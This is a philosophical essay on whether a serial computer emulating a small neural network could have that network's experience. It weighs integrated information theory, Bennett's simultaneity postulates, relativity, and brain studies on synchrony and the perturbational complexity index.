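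But a group of parts counts as a unit only if it is itself irreducible, with a greater φ than any smaller system one could define within it. The reason is that a genuine whole should not have components that lack the causal powers the whole is supposed to have. Tononi and colleagues also require that the parts of one unit not carry the influence of other units in the same complex, and that a part in the background carry the influence of only one unit.

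These restrictions on sharing seem to exclude every serial emulation, whatever the exact numbers. The processor carries the influence of A, B and C. If it belongs to A, it cannot also carry B's influence to C, and if it is in the background, it can serve only one of the three. Without the processor, the memory cells do not affect one another. The three chips that share a memory would apparently fail too, so the restrictions concern shared hardware rather than serial updating itself.

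Marshall and colleagues report that the 117-gate computer fails at coarser grains because the groups that qualify as units do not correspond to the gates it simulates, and because the bottlenecks still prevent a complex with high Φ.

Tononi and colleagues defend the restrictions by arguing that the same causal power should not count twice. If a set of neurons supports one large experience, half of the set cannot support another, because the second would exist "for free". This argument is fairly persuasive when two units would be using the same hardware at the same moment. It is less persuasive when a processor works for A at one moment and for B at another, since no single operation has to count twice. The restriction applies to this case only if a whole network step counts as one indivisible update, and someone who accepts the theory's five starting points could reasonably question that.

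### Any grain or only one

The 117-gate computer appears to implement PQRS's combinatorial state automaton (CSA). It has a separate register for each simulated gate, and at the end of every eighth update the registers hold the correct next state. Findlay and colleagues call the two systems functionally equivalent, which may mean only that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the computer also reproduces the state of each gate in PQRS.

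The claim that the computer implements the CSA is consistent with the claim that its φ is zero. Chalmers's definition requires only that the right pattern of transitions hold at some grain. Under integrated information theory, only the grain where φ is greatest counts, so the pattern has to hold there.

| | Chalmers's definition | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which grain counts? | any at which the transitions match | only the one with the greatest φ |
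| Can the same hardware have several organizations that count? | yes | no |
| Can the units share a processor? | yes, if their states have separate regions | apparently not |
| Does the copying program match the network? | yes, at the grain of network steps | almost certainly not |

The requirement of a single grain also applies to brains. Tononi and colleagues consider the possibility that the units of the brain's main complex are minicolumns, groups of 100 to 1,000 neurons. In that case, neither individual neurons nor larger regions would be units of the complex. A CSA that described the brain neuron by neuron could still be accurate, but it would not describe the brain at the grain that determines the person's experience.

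Parallel hardware does not automatically pass either. In the wired three-unit network, A, B and C count only if φ peaks at their grain rather than at the transistors' grain. Marshall and colleagues propose calculating φ for neuromorphic chips. They say such a chip might have little causal structure of the relevant kind, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a structure that matches what it simulates. The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines, and Albantakis and Tononi expect that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as ours would be conscious as we are.

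So the calculation shows that the emulation lacks the network's experience only if one also accepts that experience is identical to the causal structure of a complex, and therefore that only one grain can matter. Someone who thinks experience is an organizational invariant in Chalmers's sense can accept every number in the PQRS study but reject that identity.

### A revision that gives deterministic systems zero

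*The Problem with Phi* points out that the details of the calculation have changed with each version of the theory. The 2026 revision directly affects this example. Mayner and colleagues argue that a system makes a difference to itself only if it has alternatives available. A unit that always keeps its state has no alternatives from its own point of view, even though an experimenter could set it to another state. They therefore add a limit to φ. On the effect side, φ cannot exceed −log₂ p, where p is again the probability of the next state that the system picks out.

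If a system is deterministic, p is 1 and the limit is zero. The three-unit network now has a φ of zero at the grain of its own units. So does PQRS if its gates are deterministic, as the descriptions of the study suggest. PQRS and the whole computer then both have a φ of zero at that grain, so the contrast between them disappears.

A little noise raises φ above zero again. If each unit of the three-unit network breaks its rule one time in ten, the probability of going from 100 to 001 is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the limit is then about 0.46. Too much noise lowers φ, because a system that behaves at random does not pick out any state. For a single unit that tends to keep its state, φ peaks at 0.427, when the unit keeps its state 74.4 percent of the time.

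Mayner and colleagues think physical systems have such alternatives, partly because of randomness at the smallest scale and partly because many fine-grained states correspond to one coarse-grained state. The revision therefore probably changes little about what the theory implies for real brains and computers. However, the published comparison can no longer establish those implications unless it is repeated with noisy gates. Marshall and colleagues had already proposed adding controlled randomness to both a target system and a neuromorphic computer simulating it.

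### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, an objection to the theory based on the fact that a layered network without loops can perform the same function as a network with feedback. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) states that for any conscious system with feedback and a Φ above zero, there is a feed-forward system with the same input–output behavior and a Φ of zero. Scientists rely on reports and other behavior to find out whether someone is conscious, and these would be the same for both systems, so it seems that no experiment could confirm the theory's claim that only the system with feedback is conscious.

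A serial emulation raises the same problem even though it has feedback. It would report everything the original network would, but the theory would still imply that it did not have the same experience.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that a system without feedback can generally perform any computation. Albantakis and Tononi cite a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes for this, and conclude that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does. Hanson and Walker (2019) used the same mathematics to argue against the theory in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. They described feed-forward systems that match an integrated system's internal transitions as well as its outputs.

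*Formalizing Falsification* turns this into a dilemma about levels of description. If we infer experience from a system's behavior as a finite-state automaton, systems with the same behavior but different Φ already falsify the theory. If we infer it from the CSA that describes the system's actual components, the inference and the theory's prediction can never disagree, so no test could count against the theory. (This is the CSA of the hardware itself, not one that the hardware implements at a coarser grain.)

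Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun replied in 2019 that a science of consciousness should go beyond functionalism and behaviorism. Albantakis and Tononi do this by starting from one's own experience, which one knows about without observing any behavior, and then treating the theory as an inference to a good explanation. Marshall and colleagues add that researchers should test the theory in healthy adults, where they can be confident that consciousness is present, before extending it to machines.

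Proponents of integrated information theory cite several kinds of evidence. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but is not essential for consciousness, which they attribute to its modular, feed-forward wiring. During some seizures, large numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness, which they attribute to the brain having few distinct states available. Researchers inspired by the theory also developed a test that stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and measures the complexity of the response. The test distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anesthesia and brain injury.

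In a 2021 rejoinder, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig denied that first-person experience can rescue theories of this kind. The supporters seem right that evidence from brains can make a theory more credible, and that we often extend credible theories to cases we cannot test. But we can infer very little about an emulation from this evidence. Anesthesia and seizures change what a brain does as well as its φ, so a theory based on function can explain the same results. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that proponents of many newer theories claim to explain them. None of the evidence comes from comparing two systems with the same coarse-grained organization but different hardware.

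### Shanahan's simulated Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) tries to show that what the theory implies about simulated brains conflicts with what its supporters say about self-knowledge. He supposes that an outside computer has taken over the work of all Tononi's neurons without Tononi's knowledge. The resulting "Twin Tononi" behaves exactly as the original would, defending integrated information theory and insisting that his own consciousness is the one thing he is certain of. Someone then shows Twin Tononi a scan of what is in his head.

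Twin Tononi can refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or stop rejecting functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would choose the last. A supporter of the theory has to say that Twin Tononi is mistaken and feels nothing. But then it is unclear how the original Tononi can be certain about himself, since the same steps lead both men to say the same things, and neither measures his φ. Shanahan imagines a system that does measure its φ before saying whether it is conscious. A digital copy of that system would correctly say that it was not conscious, but people do not do this.

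Tononi and colleagues' later account of causation suggests a reply. They hold that only complexes can genuinely cause anything, so Tononi's claim to be conscious is caused by his experience, while Twin Tononi's is caused by scattered tiny fragments. But this gives neither man a way to tell which of the two he is, because the difference never affects what he thinks or says. That is a serious problem, although every theory on which a perfect functional copy could lack experience has a similar one.

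Shanahan also imagines that the change is reversible. Someone switches Tononi to the computer, tortures him, erases the memory, and switches him back. If the theory is right, nobody feels any pain, so a supporter should gladly go through this for $10,000. Shanahan doubts that anyone would agree. He is probably right, but a refusal would not show that supporters secretly reject the theory. Someone who was 90 percent sure of it could still refuse because of the one-in-ten chance of real torture.

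## The argument that the parts of an experience must occur at the same time

Integrated information theory counts against the emulation because the emulated units share hardware. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, objects to serial processing itself. He starts from the idea that a moment of experience seems unified and simultaneous. Someone who hears a sound while feeling a pinch experiences both in one moment. If a serial machine processes the sound and then the pinch, there may be no time at which it experiences both.

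### Ingredients that occur and ingredients that coincide

Bennett describes a system by the set of states it could be in, and treats a fact about the system as the set of states in which it holds. An experience is a conjunction of such facts. He calls these facts its ingredients, and the conjunction holds only in states where all of them hold. His framework, Stack Theory, describes a system at several levels, and he proves that one can translate a high-level description of an experience into a conjunction of low-level facts that holds in exactly the same states. This translation is the experience's "grounding".

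Time is a series of ticks, each of which is a smallest change in the system's state. Since a felt moment seems to last a little while, Bennett assigns it a window of Δ + 1 successive ticks. The ingredients can be present in the window in two ways:

- They occur if, for every ingredient, there is some tick at which it holds.
- They are co-instantiated if there is some tick at which every ingredient holds.

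Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but the converse is false. For example, a system might have three states, a, b and c, with ingredient p holding in a and c, and ingredient q holding in b and c. The two ingredients are compatible, because both hold in c. If the system is in a at the first tick of a two-tick window and in b at the second, p and q both occur in the window, but they never hold together because the system does not enter c.

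The same gap can occur in very different systems. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) applies this standard logic to agents built from a language model with added memory and tools. Such an agent may have access to its name at one step, its role at the next and a safety constraint at the third. It can then answer a question about each, but none of its decisions takes all three into account.

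The gap disappears if the window is a single tick or the experience has a single ingredient. Occurrence therefore depends on how one divides the experience. Suppose an experience requires the three-unit network to be in state 001. If we divide this state into "A is off", "B is off" and "C is on", it has three ingredients that could occur at different ticks. If we treat "the network is in 001" as one ingredient, it must occur at a single tick. Bennett accepts that an experience can have more than one grounding, and co-instantiation gives the same result for all of them. This is a modest reason to think co-instantiation is the better-defined condition, but not a reason to think experience requires it.

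### StrongSync, WeakSync and concurrency capacity

Bennett states two postulates about what experience requires:

- **StrongSync:** an experience happens only if all its grounded ingredients hold together at some tick in its window.
- **WeakSync:** an experience happens only if each of its grounded ingredients holds at some tick in its window, and some experiences happen without the ingredients ever all holding together.

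In the version published in May 2026, Bennett renamed StrongSync "Chord", after notes played together, and WeakSync "Arpeggio", after notes played in turn. They cannot both be true, because the second half of WeakSync contradicts StrongSync. Neither gives a sufficient condition for experience, so a machine could satisfy StrongSync and experience nothing.

To connect the postulates to hardware, Bennett imagines n contributors, each active or inactive at every tick. A machine's concurrency capacity, c, is the largest number that can be active at one tick. A strictly serial machine has a capacity of 1. The theorem is that if c is less than n, the machine never has all n contributors active together, however long the window, because at most c can be active at any tick. All n activities still occur within the window, though, if each contributor gets a turn.

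Under StrongSync, then, a strictly serial machine cannot have any experience that requires two or more contributors to be active at once, but under WeakSync it might.

The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of capacity, so the argument depends on two premises that it does not prove. One is StrongSync, which Bennett calls defeasible and supports with studies of coordinated brain activity. The other is that the ingredients of an experience are the activity of its contributors, rather than states those contributors have left behind. The verdict on the three-unit emulation depends on this second premise, which is easy to miss.

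### Testing the argument on three units

In the copying program, the first three lines compute the next states of A, B and C, and the last three copy them into the main cells. Each line counts as one tick. If the ingredients are the three computations, they fit in a window of three ticks but never coincide, as the theorem requires when n is 3 and c is 1.

If the ingredients are stored values, all three are present at the same time once the processor has written them. When the network starts from 100, the spare cells hold the complete new state, 001, after the third line. The main cells hold it after the sixth line and keep it while the processor runs the first three lines of the next network step. The main cells therefore hold a complete state at four of every six moments and a mixture of old and new values at the other two.

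An intermediate option is to count a stored value only while the processor is reading it. The first line reads B and C, the second reads A and C, and the third reads A and B. Every pair of values is therefore in use together at some tick, but all three are never in use at once.

| What counts as an ingredient | When it holds for A, B and C | Do all three coincide? |
|---|---|---|
| The processor is computing the unit's next state | A: line 1; B: line 2; C: line 3 | never |
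| The processor is reading the unit's present state | A: lines 2 and 3; B: lines 1 and 3; C: lines 1 and 2 | never, only in pairs |
| The unit's cell holds its value in the present network state | all three from the end of one network step until copying starts in the next | yes |

Bennett's Proposition 2 covers the last row. It states that if every ingredient, once it holds, keeps holding until the end of the window, then ingredients that occur are also co-instantiated, because they all hold at the tick when the last one arrives. The proof requires this persistence only in the window in question, although Bennett defines persistence as applying to every window of the run. With overlapping windows of two or more ticks, that definition would mean that an ingredient never stops holding once it has started, which is false of any memory cell that changes. The new values in the spare cells meet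 the condition the proof requires, since each stays in place from when the processor writes it until after the third line.

Bennett proposes measuring the gap by comparing the shortest window in which all the ingredients occur with the shortest in which they occur at the same time. In a single run of the same machine, the three computations all occur within a window of three ticks, but never at the same time, so the second window does not exist. The three stored values are all present in a single tick, so both windows are one tick long.

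Even the distinction between events and stored values depends on how the machine is described. "The processor is updating A" is true for one tick. "The processor has updated A in this network step" stays true until the step ends, and it is a fact about the machine's present state, because the processor's position in the program shows whether A has been updated. The version with a pointer makes the distinction even less clear. When the pointer flips, A goes off and C goes on at the same tick. So a strictly serial machine can change several units at once, if what matters is the change of state rather than the work that led up to it.

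### What supports each choice

The best reason for choosing activity is that the parts of an experience are supposed to affect one another. Bennett requires each ingredient to act on the others while they act on it. The emulation's stored values do not act on one another in this way, which is also why they failed Shiller's condition of causal integration.

However, Bennett's formal definitions give no reason to prefer activity over stored states. Any set of states can be an ingredient, and "cell A holds 0" and "the processor is updating A" both pick out sets of states. The combinatorial state automaton (CSA) that the emulation implements also consists of states, and its definition doesn't mention the activity that produces them. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) lists membrane potentials and the states of synapses, along with the firing of neurons, among the things a brain's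 full physical state might include. A synapse can store its strength for a long time without transmitting anything. If such a state can be an ingredient of an experience, it is hard to see why a memory cell's state could not be.

StrongSync is only a necessary condition, so counting stored values doesn't commit anyone to saying that a printed list of every neuron's state is conscious. The list would satisfy StrongSync but fail other conditions, such as making the right transitions.

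Perrier and Bennett adopt a rule for language model agents that falls between these positions. Information counts as active only if it is present where it can affect the next step of inference, not if it merely sits in an outside store. The rule seems sensible, but applying it to the emulation requires deciding whether "the next step" is a machine step or a network step. If it is a machine step, at most two of the three values are active at a time. If it is a network step, all three are active at its start, since changing any one of them would change the result.

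So the argument needs both the claim that the parts of an experience must occur at the same time and the claim that those parts are activities, timed by the processor's steps. Bennett himself points out that real machines are not perfectly sequential, and that the practical question is which scale of concurrency matters. An ordinary memory chip, for instance, holds millions of values at once, and keeping them there takes physical work. The two sides would disagree about whether that work is the relevant kind of contribution.

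### Representing things as simultaneous

A different reply is that a person can experience two things as simultaneous without two simultaneous events in the brain. In *Time and the observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) distinguish the time a signal represents from the time when the representing happens. They illustrate this with the British Empire before the telegraph. In January 1815, British soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Belgium. An official in Calcutta might have heard about the battle before the treaty, but he could still work out the right order from the dates on the letters.

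Dennett and Kinsbourne think the brain has similar freedom. A signal from the toe takes longer to reach the brain than one from the forehead, but it would be bad engineering for the brain to delay every forehead signal in case a toe signal was on its way. The brain can register the two touches at different times and still treat them as simultaneous. In their view, there is no place in the brain where everything comes together, and the processes behind a single judgment may be spread over several hundred milliseconds.

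One of their examples is an experiment by Kolers and von Grünau in which two spots of different colors flashed one after the other in different places. People saw a single spot that moved and abruptly changed color halfway. The brain could not have produced the new color until the second spot flashed, yet people reported seeing the change before the spot arrived. The order of events in the experience evidently differed from the order in which the brain received the information.

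This weakens the introspective support for StrongSync. The apparent simultaneity of an experience is part of its content and doesn't establish when the underlying events happen. The emulation could represent a sound and a pinch as simultaneous while computing one after the other.

The distinction does not refute StrongSync, however. Bennett could say that his postulate concerns what makes several contents part of one experience, whatever times they represent. Dennett and Kinsbourne would resist the question of what makes them part of one experience, because they deny that there is a single definitive stream of consciousness, with a fact about exactly what is in it at each moment. Someone who finds that denial implausible can accept their distinction and still ask whether the events behind one experience have to overlap in time.

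They also observe that every event in the nervous system that carries information lasts for some time. StrongSync can accommodate this, since events that last can overlap. The ingredients must have some duration, because if they were instantaneous changes, those in a brain would hardly ever coincide exactly, and brains would fail the test along with serial machines. If the ingredients are computations, the emulation still fails, because each of its three lines lasts for some time but they do not overlap.

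### Simultaneity in relativity

According to special relativity, two events in different places can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another moving relative to the first. Pruss (2025), in *An argument for dualism from Special Relativity and unity of consciousness*, imagines two conscious states that involve different brain regions and overlap for only a picosecond. Light travels about 0.3 millimeters in that time, so if the regions are far enough apart, the states overlap for some observers and not for others. Pruss argues that if there is always an absolute fact about whether two conscious states are simultaneous, the mind cannot be physical. He adds that a physicalist should probably deny that there is always such a fact.

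The same reasoning is a problem for StrongSync if it requires ingredients in different places to hold at exactly the same instant. *Qualia share their correlates' locations* (Sinhababu, 2023) uses the underlying physics to argue that the elements of experience are located where their physical correlates are, since anything that shares a time with a physical event for every observer must also share its location. This principle also implies that momentary events in different places cannot be simultaneous for every observer. *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity* (2010) uses relativity in arguing that experience must be dynamic and not static.

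In practice the difficulty for StrongSync is small. A reader commenting on an earlier post by Pruss (2017) points out that light could cross a brain in about a nanosecond, whereas experience changes over about a tenth of a second. If two activities overlap for longer than light takes to travel between them, they overlap for every observer. Bennett could require an overlap of that length and give up almost nothing.

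Relativity does not make the emulation's computations simultaneous for any observer either. One processor computes the next states of A, B and C in turn, in the same place, so all observers agree on the order.

*Relativity, brains and the unity of consciousness* (Pruss, 2020) contains a suggestion that is more useful to a defender of the emulation. Pruss thinks a careful materialist might say that the mind has its own timeline, much as a computer does. Signals take time to pass through a processor's circuits, but its clock defines a series of ticks, and programmers can treat everything between two ticks as instantaneous. Pruss doubts that the brain has such a global clock. The wired three-unit network does have one, though, and in the emulation each return of the processor to the first line of the program marks a tick. On this timeline, all three units change together in both machines. Bennett's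 framework includes such timelines, since it allows a higher level to have its own ticks, each covering any number of basic ones. StrongSync amounts to the claim that only the basic ticks count for experience.

### Signal delay and two-way exchange

Three lamps lit at the same instant are co-instantiated, but nothing unites them. Bennett's *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* therefore adds a second postulate, that the places contributing to an experience must also be able to exchange signals in both directions within the experience's time window.

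Because signals take time, this limits how far apart the places can be. Let θ be the length of the window and v the highest speed of a signal. If a signal has to go from one place to another and back within θ, at least one of the two trips takes no more than θ/2, so the places are at most vθ/2 apart. If every place must exchange signals directly with every other, that is also the greatest possible diameter of the whole system. If they exchange signals only with a central hub, two places can be twice as far apart, because each needs to be within vθ/2 of the hub. The general formula is

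D ≤ κvθ,

where D is the diameter and κ is half the number of links on the longest route that signals need to take. For a window of 20 milliseconds and signals that travel at 10 meters per second, the limit is 20 centimeters with a hub and 10 centimeters without one.

Bennett compares this with published estimates of how long signals take to cross between the two halves of the brain in 15 primates from 14 species. In about 27 percent of the animals, signals in nerve fibers of median thickness took more than 25 milliseconds to cross one way. An experience that involved both halves of such a brain would need a longer window than that. The comparison suggests that the limit is realistic in size, but it does not test whether experience requires two-way exchange.

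Bennett concludes that ordinary computers do not allow the required exchange or co-instantiation. His conclusion about exchange does not seem to follow from the formula. Signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so a window of 20 milliseconds would allow a machine thousands of kilometers across. In the emulation, A can affect C in one network step and C can affect A in the next. This round trip takes 12 machine steps, or 12 nanoseconds at a billion steps per second. The emulation therefore easily meets the exchange requirement, unless Bennett also requires the exchange to avoid the processor. But his hub arrangement already lets places communicate through an intermediary.

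The second postulate may weaken the case for the first. Signals between distant neurons take milliseconds, so at any instant each neuron is responding to what the others did slightly earlier. If mutual influence unites an experience, it does so over a stretch of time and not at an instant. One could then require exchange without requiring co-instantiation. Bennett acknowledges that the limit on size depends on both postulates, and he describes how researchers could find evidence against co-instantiation. They would look for periods in which all the ingredients occur but never all at once, and check whether some independent sign of a unified experience is still present.

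A processor emulating a whole brain at a billion neuron updates per second would need 86 seconds to update all 86 billion neurons once. If the window is a fixed length of time, such as the tens to hundreds of milliseconds that experiments on perception suggest, the neurons' contributions would not all occur within one window, and the emulation would violate WeakSync as well as StrongSync. It could satisfy WeakSync only if the window lengthened to match the machine's slower pace.

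### Whether the timing between steps matters

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a reason to think that a system's pace may matter to its experience. He points out that an algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not the time between them. Two steps could be a microsecond or a million years apart, and the computation would be the same. Living things cannot pause like this, because they have to keep resisting decay. Seth also thinks that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to the next.

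In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists fine-grained timing among the properties that computation leaves out and consciousness might depend on. He presents this as one possibility among several and does not claim to have shown that conscious machines are impossible.

Bennett asks whether contributions coincide, while Seth asks whether the intervals between events are right. A machine could pass either test and fail the other. If three chips update together but wait a year between network steps, their contributions coincide but the intervals are wrong. A serial emulation of three units could finish each network step early and then wait, so that every new state appeared exactly when the wired network would have produced it. Its timing would be right at the level of network steps, even though no two of its computations coincided.

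Even the order of the steps is only partly fixed in the emulation, since the first three lines of the copying program can run in any order. Seth's concern about timing applies to digital computers in general, serial or parallel, because someone can slow or stop a parallel machine's clock too.

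## What brain recordings say about whether contributions must coincide

Bennett cites three studies of human brains to support StrongSync, the postulate that the parts of an experience must all hold at one instant. He says the studies make WeakSync, which lets the parts occur at different instants, much less compelling, but do not prove StrongSync.

*Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a review of research on brain rhythms, describes an older form of this idea, the "40 Hz hypothesis", according to which the brain binds activity in different places together by making it oscillate in step. Under this hypothesis, such synchrony in the gamma band, roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second, is a neural correlate of conscious perception. In one experiment, a cat saw a different image with each eye, and gamma synchrony in its brain indicated which of the two it perceived.

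### Seen and unseen words

In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) showed 15 people a word for 33 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after it. About half a second later a second word appeared, and people had to say whether it was the same. The researchers made the first word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the masks. People answered correctly 94.5 percent of the time when it was visible and 52.2 percent when it was not, which is no better than guessing. The brain still processed the invisible words, because in a separate test 20 people classified a word 15 milliseconds faster when a hidden word just before it belonged to the same category.

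Melloni and colleagues recorded from 64 scalp electrodes. Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, activity at 50 to 57 cycles per second was more synchronized across the scalp for visible words than for invisible ones, though the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.044). The strength of that activity did not differ. They propose that this brief synchrony gives a word access to consciousness, but leave open whether it is the neural correlate of awareness or only starts the processes that lead to it.

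*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, which used electrodes inside the skull, also found more long-distance synchrony for words that people could see. But the increase appeared 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word, in the slower beta band, and there was no increase in the high-gamma band. Synchrony accompanied seeing a word in both studies, but its timing and frequency differed.

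Waves in these studies can also count as synchronous without coinciding. On each trial, the researchers measured how far the wave at one electrode lagged behind the wave at another. Their index is 1 if the lag is the same on every trial, whatever its length, and 0 if the lags are random. At 50 cycles per second, for example, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. A lag of 5 milliseconds on every trial gives an index of 1, whereas lags spread evenly over the cycle, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 milliseconds on four trials, give 0. Melloni and colleagues report that the lags in their data did not center on zero, which they use as evidence that the electrodes were not simply picking up the same source, since that would produce no lag.

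A strictly serial emulation would get a perfect score on this index. In the copying program for the three-unit network, the processor computes B's next state one machine step after A's on every round, a constant lag of one-sixth of a cycle. So the index cannot distinguish contributions that coincide from those that follow one another at regular intervals, and that difference is what matters for StrongSync.

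### Magnetic pulses in waking and sleep

Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, tested whether activity in one part of the brain still affects other parts during sleep. They stimulated the right premotor cortex, near the front of the brain, in six people with a magnetic coil and recorded the response with 60 scalp electrodes. When the participants were awake, the stimulated area responded after about 15 milliseconds, and waves of activity then moved to connected areas several centimeters away, on both sides of the brain, for about 300 milliseconds. During non-REM sleep, when people often report little or no experience, the first response was stronger but stayed in the stimulated area and ended within 150 milliseconds.

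Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues found a similar breakdown in people who had lost consciousness under the sedative midazolam (*Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*).

These experiments test causal influence well, because the researchers caused activity in one place and watched whether it reached others. But they provide little support for the idea that contributions must coincide, since the areas in the waking brain responded at different times. Synchrony also seems to be a poor proxy for whatever consciousness requires, because it doesn't reliably track consciousness. Massimini and colleagues point out that synchrony between distant areas persists or even increases during non-REM sleep, while the areas' ability to affect one another breaks down. They also cite a study in which gamma synchrony was as low in REM sleep, when dreams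 are often vivid, as in non-REM sleep, and report that it can be high under anesthesia.

### The perturbational complexity index

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to turn the brain's response to a magnetic pulse into a single number, the perturbational complexity index. The researchers estimated which places in the cortex were active at each moment during the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse, and recorded the results as a table of 1s and 0s. They then compressed the table much as a computer compresses a file. The index is the size of the compressed table, adjusted for how much activity the original contained. The researchers calculated it for 208 sessions with 52 people.

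| Condition | People | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep or anesthesia | 24 of the same people | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralyzed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The index was also 0.46 for one person in REM sleep, who reported a dream on waking. The separation between conscious and unconscious people is impressive, although the number of patients is small.

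A response that stays in one place gets a low score, and so does a widespread response that is the same everywhere, because a repetitive table compresses well. In one sleeping person, a weak pulse produced a local response and a strong pulse activated many areas for a few hundred milliseconds, yet the scores were 0.21 and 0.23. The index is high only when many areas respond in different ways, including at different times. This requirement is compatible with both StrongSync and WeakSync, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

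One can apply the same kind of test to the three-unit network. Suppose the network is in state 100 and someone turns C on. The table shows which units then differ from what they would otherwise have been.

| Network steps after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A differs | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B differs | yes | yes | no | no |
| C differs | no | no | yes | yes |

The wired network and the serial emulation produce the same table, so any index calculated from it is the same for both. The emulation therefore preserves the kind of response that the index measures, provided that time is counted in network steps. An index calculated over 300 milliseconds of real time could differ, but only because one machine is faster. All the evidence for the index comes from people, so this does not make it a test for consciousness in machines.

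### Delays in the brain and in perception

The signal delays on which Bennett bases his size limit are also long compared with a gamma cycle. A delay of 10 milliseconds is half a cycle at 50 cycles per second. Two areas can still be active at exactly the same time, for example when a third area drives both through paths of equal length, but then they need not affect each other.

People may perceive simultaneous changes at different times. In 1997, Moutoussis and Zeki showed people a pattern that repeatedly changed both its color and its direction of motion, and asked which color went with which direction. People answered as if they saw a change of color about 70 to 80 milliseconds before a change of direction that happened at the same time. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that the brain processes color and motion separately, and that people become aware of color before motion.

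This fits Dennett and Kinsbourne's view that the brain need not delay faster signals to wait for slower ones. It less clearly supports WeakSync. On Moutoussis and Zeki's interpretation, people pair a color with the direction whose processing finishes at the same time, even if the two were not on the screen together. A defender of StrongSync could cite that as support. Nishida and Johnston later argued that the effect comes from how people match the two kinds of change, not from a difference in processing time. If they are right, we can infer little from the experiment about when the underlying brain events occur.

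If the brain's responses to color and motion each last 200 milliseconds and one starts 80 milliseconds after the other, they still overlap for 120 milliseconds, which satisfies StrongSync.

### Synchrony during an experience that lasts

The largest relevant study is the Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which reports results for 256 people. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as a failure, and researchers who favored neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

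People looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain (the early visual areas V1 and V2, and those that respond selectively to faces or objects) would stay synchronized in the gamma band for as long as the person saw the image. To test this, the consortium used magnetic recordings outside the head in 102 people and implanted electrodes in 34 patients with epilepsy, though it later excluded some of the data. Brain scans of another 120 people were too slow to test the timing.

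The implanted electrodes did not show the predicted synchrony. They showed some synchrony between these areas, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, was at 2 to 25 cycles per second, and mostly reflected the initial response to the image. A second measure, which tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together, showed a connection in the gamma band for objects, but it was also brief.

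The negative result is not conclusive. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in V1 or V2. The evidence against gamma synchrony from the implants ranged from almost none to moderate (Bayes factors of 1.15 to 4.9). The magnetic recordings gave somewhat more consistent evidence, with all Bayes factors above 3.

Of 657 electrodes implanted at the back of the brain, 25 did record other activity that lasted as long as the image. Using recordings from the electrodes there, a computer could also tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy for about as long as the image was visible. So the experience apparently continued, as did activity carrying information about it, without any detectable lasting synchrony.

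This result weakens the case for synchrony as a continuing requirement for experience, but it does not refute StrongSync. Two areas that are both active for a second overlap throughout it, even if their rhythms are unrelated. Ferrante and colleagues also note that theories based on synchrony do not all make the exact prediction that failed. For Bennett, the result is mainly a reason not to treat measurements of synchrony as measurements of co-instantiation.

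*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a more recent discussion of the consortium's results, likewise locates the more important lesson in the measurements, not in the theories. Koch, Massimini and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, had already described some proposed electrical markers of consciousness as illusory and preferred measures of how varied and integrated brain activity is. (Several of them helped to develop the perturbational complexity index.)

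Animal studies may provide better data because they can record individual neurons, which the human study did not do. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in mice and nonhuman primates.

### What all these studies leave unchanged

Millions of neurons are active at once in every condition that these studies compare, including when a person is in non-REM sleep or fails to notice a word. The conditions differ in how well brain areas affect one another, how regular their timing is, and how varied their responses are. Because simultaneous activity is present in all of them, these experiments cannot show that consciousness needs it.

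The missing comparison is easier to see in the three-unit network. There, one can vary two things independently: whether the units affect one another, and whether the machine produces their new states at the same time.

| | New states produced together | New states produced in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Units affect one another | wired network | serial emulation |
| Units do not affect one another | three tape players, one for each unit | one tape player that writes to A, B and C in turn |

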